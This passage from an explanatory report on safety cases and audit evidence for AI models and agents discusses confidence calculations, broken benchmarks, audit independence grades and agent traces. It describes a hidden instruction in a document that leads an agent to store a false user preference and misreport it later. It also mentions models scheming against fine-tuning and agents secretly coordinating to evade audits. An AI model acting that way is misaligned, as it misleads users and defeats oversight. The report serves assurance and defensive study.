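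The work programme in EUROCAE's *WG 114* schedules supporting information for June 2027, along with a study of what the guidelines would lack for reinforcement learning. Until a regulator accepts the guidelines as a way to comply with its rules, a manufacturer must agree with that regulator on what evidence can replace the link from requirement to code for each project.

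## Safety claims about general-purpose AI models and agents

A pedestrian detector does one job, so its developer can at least try to list what it has to get right. Developers can't do this for a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, because customers use it for tasks as different as drafting contracts and searching software for security flaws. They can instead pick a harm, such as cyberattacks, and argue that releasing the model will not cause too much of it. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, that can take many steps without a person checking each one. A safety case for an agent therefore has to cover its actions as well as the text it writes.

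### What developers argue and what outsiders can trace

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause a given harm. A control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but safeguards will prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will not. In 2025, they thought inability arguments might be enough for the models of the time, and expected developers to need stronger arguments as models improved.

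The evidence for all three usually comes from a few kinds of record. Red-teaming, in the table below, means having people try to make a model misbehave or try to get past its safeguards.

| Evidence | What it can show | What an outsider needs to trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Which tasks the model completed | The tasks, the model version, the scoring rule and the model's attempts |
| Red-team report | Which attacks worked | The attackers' skills, their time, the attacks they tried and the safeguards in place |
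| Log | What an agent did | Who could have altered the log, and what it leaves out |
| Developer's statement | What the developer believes or intends | The records behind the statement |

Outsiders mostly rely on developers' own accounts, such as OpenAI's September 2026 text on safety cases for frontier training and Anthropic's risk reports. They can trace a claim only as far as the developer has published the supporting records. If a document gives a test score without the tasks or the model's attempts, readers have only the developer's statement to go on. Outside evaluators may see more, but they can still depend on the developer, as METR did for its three figures on GPT-5.6 Sol.

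Developers also have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. ISO 26262 sets out what a carmaker must do at each ASIL, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI models have no comparable standard.

### A cyber-misuse case worked through

Barrett and colleagues expanded part of a published template for an inability argument. The argument's top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim is that the system would not make conventional attacks more effective, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the second subclaim relies on noticing such an attack after release and shutting the system down quickly.

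The argument for a quick shutdown is that the developer needs at most seven days in total for three steps. Each step has evidence and a premise that makes the evidence relevant. For the last step, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the premise is that the test resembled a real emergency.

| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
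| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh number, 0.8, is the confidence that the steps follow one another without delay. Multiplying all seven gives 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. The weakest-link rule gives 0.60 and the mean is 0.79, so a manager who saw only the mean might think the case was nearly ready.

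To reach 95% by multiplication, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements. The full safety case has many more elements, so the developer would need even higher confidence in each.

Barrett and colleagues also consider two defeaters. Novel attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks, and managers might ignore the shutdown procedure because of pressure to keep the system online. They suppose that refuting the first would raise the 0.6 in the table to 0.85 and the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second would raise the 0.8 for the shutdown test to 0.9 and the product from 0.17 to 0.20. Refuting both would raise the product only to 0.28, so the developer probably needs a different argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest finding several separate lines of support for one claim, or making a weaker claim, for example that losses above a stated amount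 have less than a stated probability.

The first defeater may well be true. If it is, and the developer cannot fix the problem, the seven-day claim is unsupported whatever the product is. The developer might try to accept slow detection as a residual doubt, but under Assurance 2.0 it would first have to assess the risk, which means estimating the likelihood and harm of an attack that nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing that society or the affected systems could recover from such an attack, but they do not solve the estimation problem.

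### Where the probabilities come from

Barrett and colleagues chose the seven numbers for illustration. They doubt that a developer could justify 99.3% for many real claims, because some depend on how people will behave in a future emergency. They also question whether the steps are independent, which multiplying the numbers requires. Monitoring, revision and shutdown might share a budget, a team and the same research, so one shortage could delay all three. The sum-of-doubts rule does not assume independence, although they say it does.

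They tried to make such estimates easier to reproduce by simulating a panel of experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each given a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. But calibration doesn't measure whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, since someone who always gives the average frequency of such events is perfectly calibrated.

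Barrett and colleagues then had the panel assess eight defeaters of the cyber-misuse template. The panel gave probabilities of 62% to 73% to seven of them and a probability of 19% to the eighth, which was that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but its estimates could still be wrong, because 50 copies of one model can share the same mistake. The researchers used simulated experts partly because they had no access to real ones, and they expect developers to rely on human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI.

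Safety engineers are generally sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

### When a benchmark turns out to be broken

A test result can lose its value as evidence long after a developer has cited it. In July 2026, an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks for AI models, found that about 30% of its public tasks were broken.

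A broken task may reject a correct program or accept a faulty one. Suppose a model passed 50 of 100 tasks, and 30 of the 100 were broken. If it failed all the broken tasks, it passed 50 of the 70 sound ones, or 71%. If it passed them all, it passed only 20 of the sound ones, or 29%. The 50% score could therefore greatly understate or overstate the model's ability.

In a safety case that cited the score, a dependency record would have reopened claims such as these:

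| Claim that depends on the score | Why the developer should recheck it |
|---|---|
| The model cannot automate most of the developer's own research | Tasks that reject correct programs make the model look weaker than it is |
| The new version is no more capable than the old one, so the old safety case still applies | Broken tasks can hide a difference between the versions |
| The model reads code well enough to monitor another agent | Tasks that accept faulty programs make the model look better than it is |

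It would also have reopened every claim above them, up to the top claim. A claim supported only by a red-team report would have stayed closed. If the benchmark also had private tasks produced by the same process, the developer should check results on those too, because the process is a common source.

A hash check would not have triggered this review, because the tasks had been broken from the beginning and had not changed. Someone has to enter the audit's finding in the evidence graph, as with the out-of-focus camera in the braking example.

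### Evidence from the system itself

With an AI agent, much of the evidence about what happened comes from the agent itself, including its explanations, stored memories and sometimes its logs. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) shows how a false record can arise without anyone editing a file. An agent reads an untrusted document containing a hidden instruction saying that the user prefers to make data public. While tidying its memory, the agent saves this as a user preference. In a later session, it retrieves the entry and tells the user that they asked for the information to be public.

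The memory system may work correctly and return exactly what the agent stored. A digital signature could prove which document the instruction came from, but not that the user ever had the preference. If the agent summarises the entry several times, later searches may return several records that agree, even though they all come from the same document.

He and Yu trace each record to its original sources and treat two records as independent only if both have recognised sources and share none. A record of unknown origin therefore cannot corroborate anything.

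They also require a check before the agent makes a statement about itself or its user. The statement must have enough support, still be current and be something the recipient may see. In 24 handwritten test cases, the check blocked all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones. A simpler rule that checked only source labels allowed 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. The cases show that the program follows its rules on structured input, but they don't test whether a language model could correctly extract the claims from ordinary conversation, which a real product would need.

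### Grading the independence of an audit

A company might use one AI agent to check another. The two may look independent because different teams run them, but they can make the same mistakes if they use the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. Their term "substrate" means the technical components an AI system depends on, including its model, tools and hosting.

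| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | How far the evidence resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model version, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs under the provider's control |
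| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes are detectable |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No learned component, and a separate path to the data | Records from protected hardware, or with a mathematical proof of how the system produced them |

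The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who uses the audited company's model and relies on the agent's own account therefore gets 0. If either side keeps the origin of its model secret, the second grade cannot exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the opinion.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an agent that compares a company's orders, invoices and deliveries. The internal audit team runs a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. These arrangements get grades of 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. They then calculate how often the audit would reveal a fault that the first agent had missed:

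1. Each agent misses 10% of faults. The beta factor, the share of misses with a common cause, is 0.90, so both agents miss 9% of all faults for the same reason.
2. Each agent misses about 1.1% of the remaining faults independently. Together they miss about 9.01% of all faults.
3. The first agent misses 10% of faults, and the second also misses 9.01 of those 10 percentage points. It therefore catches about 9.9% of what the first one missed.
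4. The audit team reports 60% of what the second agent catches. The audit therefore reveals 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, of the faults that the first agent missed.

The 5.9% rate applies to two of the four kinds of fault in the example: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning, and a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The rate is zero for the other two, which are an operator rewriting the log and secret coordination between the agents. The model assumes that an auditor can detect either of these only with records that reveal tampering, and logs under the provider's control don't reveal it.

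All these results come from a mathematical model with declared parameters. Ghanem and Al-Bander did not measure the 0.90, the 60% or the detection rate in any real audit. When they vary the beta factor from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting the results as expected detection rates for a real system. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors might find themselves, and it does not penalize false alarms.

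It is more useful for comparing audit arrangements. An outside firm that uses the same model family detects 8.9% of the hardest kind of fault, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with a different model and better-protected records detects 51.6%, or 30.6% if the different model helps less than assumed. A regulator-appointed auditor with a different model but only the provider's logs detects none. These comparisons suggest that before paying for an outside auditor, a company should check which model and records the auditor will use.

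Buying from different vendors may not provide much independence either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. The earlier formula for the effective number of sources then gives a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were scoring text, not looking for faults, so it is unknown whether AI auditors are as strongly correlated.

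### Does the lowest grade work better than the mean?

The three grades have 64 possible combinations. For each, Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the results of several combining rules with the modelled detection rate for the hardest kind of fault, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Overstates detection | Understates detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.2% of combinations | 4.7% |
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
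| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full marks for three 3s, otherwise zero | 0% | 35.9% |

The mean does badly because good grades in two respects hide a zero in the third. Several rules, including the lowest grade, rarely overstate detection, but a rule can do that by giving almost everyone zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer the lowest grade because it understates detection less than the other pessimistic rules and shows which respect is weakest. They also argue that someone seeking an undeserved good opinion only has to defeat the audit in one respect.

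That argument requires a 2 in one column to mean about as much as a 2 in another, and no measurement shows that it does. Splitting one grade into two could change the overall result even if the audit stayed the same. Using the lowest grade as the overall grade also ranks some audits wrongly. In the model, an audit graded 1, 3 and 3 detects 51.6% of the hardest faults and one with three 2s detects 45.8%, but the first gets the lower overall grade.

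The mean of an audit's three grades ranks audits by detection about as well as the lowest grade does. This result depends on the assumption that an agent reviewing its own work never reveals anything. If such reviews report 20% of what they catch, the mean ranks audits better. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades alongside the overall grade.

### An unaltered record may be incomplete

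The evidence grade indicates who could have changed a record without anyone noticing, but not what the record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a web-monitoring company that read at most 8,388,608 bytes of each page. If a page was longer, the company could still correctly hash and sign what it had read, but the genuine, unaltered record would describe only the beginning of the page. The company excluded 82 of its 3,413 addresses because it might not have read those pages completely.

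An agent's log can have the same problem. A company might sign a record of every payment an agent makes through its main banking connection, when the agent can also make payments through a browser. The signatures will be valid, but the log will omit any browser payments.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. A record without this information can support conclusions only about what was observed. They keep this information separate from the grade for tampering, because someone could alter a complete record or sign an incomplete one.

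Ghanem and Al-Bander also note that the logging duty in the EU's AI Act does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

### What agent traces leave out

A trace is the record of an agent's run, including its instructions, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and its answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works related to such traces and found three gaps:

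- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and recovering from failures.
- None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from sources to final action.
- Developers of the systems they reviewed report little about protecting traces against tampering.

Because of the third gap, few of these systems' records could be shown to score above 1 for evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. But a system may still have protection that was not reported. Wang and colleagues also caution that they may have missed some works, because they searched by following citations from 15 starting points, and that 17 of the 71 works were preprints without peer review.

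The evidence that supports an agent's conclusion can differ from the information that influenced it. A false memory can cause an agent to send a payment without justifying it, and a document might justify the payment even though the agent never used it. A reviewer checking whether the payment was right needs to know what supports it, while an engineer trying to prevent the next mistake needs to know what influenced the agent.

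The strength of a link also depends on how it arose. Software around the agent can record that a tool call used a file, but a person or another program has to infer whether the file changed the agent's decision. Links that the agent itself declares, such as a citation or an explanation of its reasoning, are the weakest. Wang and colleagues point out that such an explanation is only more text from the model, not an observation of how the model reached its answer.

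An engineer can find out whether a file changed a decision by rerunning the agent without it and comparing the results. More detailed logs do not solve this problem, so Wang and colleagues recommend paying for the ability to replay runs before paying to record every word. Some agents choose their actions partly at random, so the engineer may need several runs with and without the file to separate its effect from chance.

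### A cited source may not have shaped the answer

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) applies this kind of test to answers with citations. The system gives a small language model ten passages and a question that requires information from more than one. Faizan and Alharthi separately check whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected articles, and whether removing each passage changes the output.

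The model answered 54% of 7,405 questions correctly, and its citations scored an average of 72% for matching the expected articles, so correct citations did not guarantee a correct answer. The citation score compared only article titles. Even a perfect score would not show that a passage supported the exact statement beside it.

In one example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The citations passed the check, but removing one of the cited passages had only a weak effect on the output, smaller than the effect of removing any one of seven passages the model had not cited.

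This example shows that citation and influence can differ, but not how often they do. Faizan and Alharthi did not measure influence on the full set of questions because it would have taken about 11 runs per question. Their results table lists an overall influence score of 0.0000, but they label the measurement as switched off, so the zero does not mean that the passages had no influence.

The measure of influence is also rough. It mainly counts changes in the answer's words, so a reworded answer can count as a change even if it means the same. A passage usually counts as influential if it scores at or above the median for that question, so at least half the passages normally qualify, however small their effects. If two passages contain the same fact, removing only one may leave the answer unchanged, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

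A developer who uses a model to draft part of a safety case should record every document the model received, including those it did not cite. If one of these documents later turns out to be wrong, a reviewer who searches only the citations could miss its influence on the draft.
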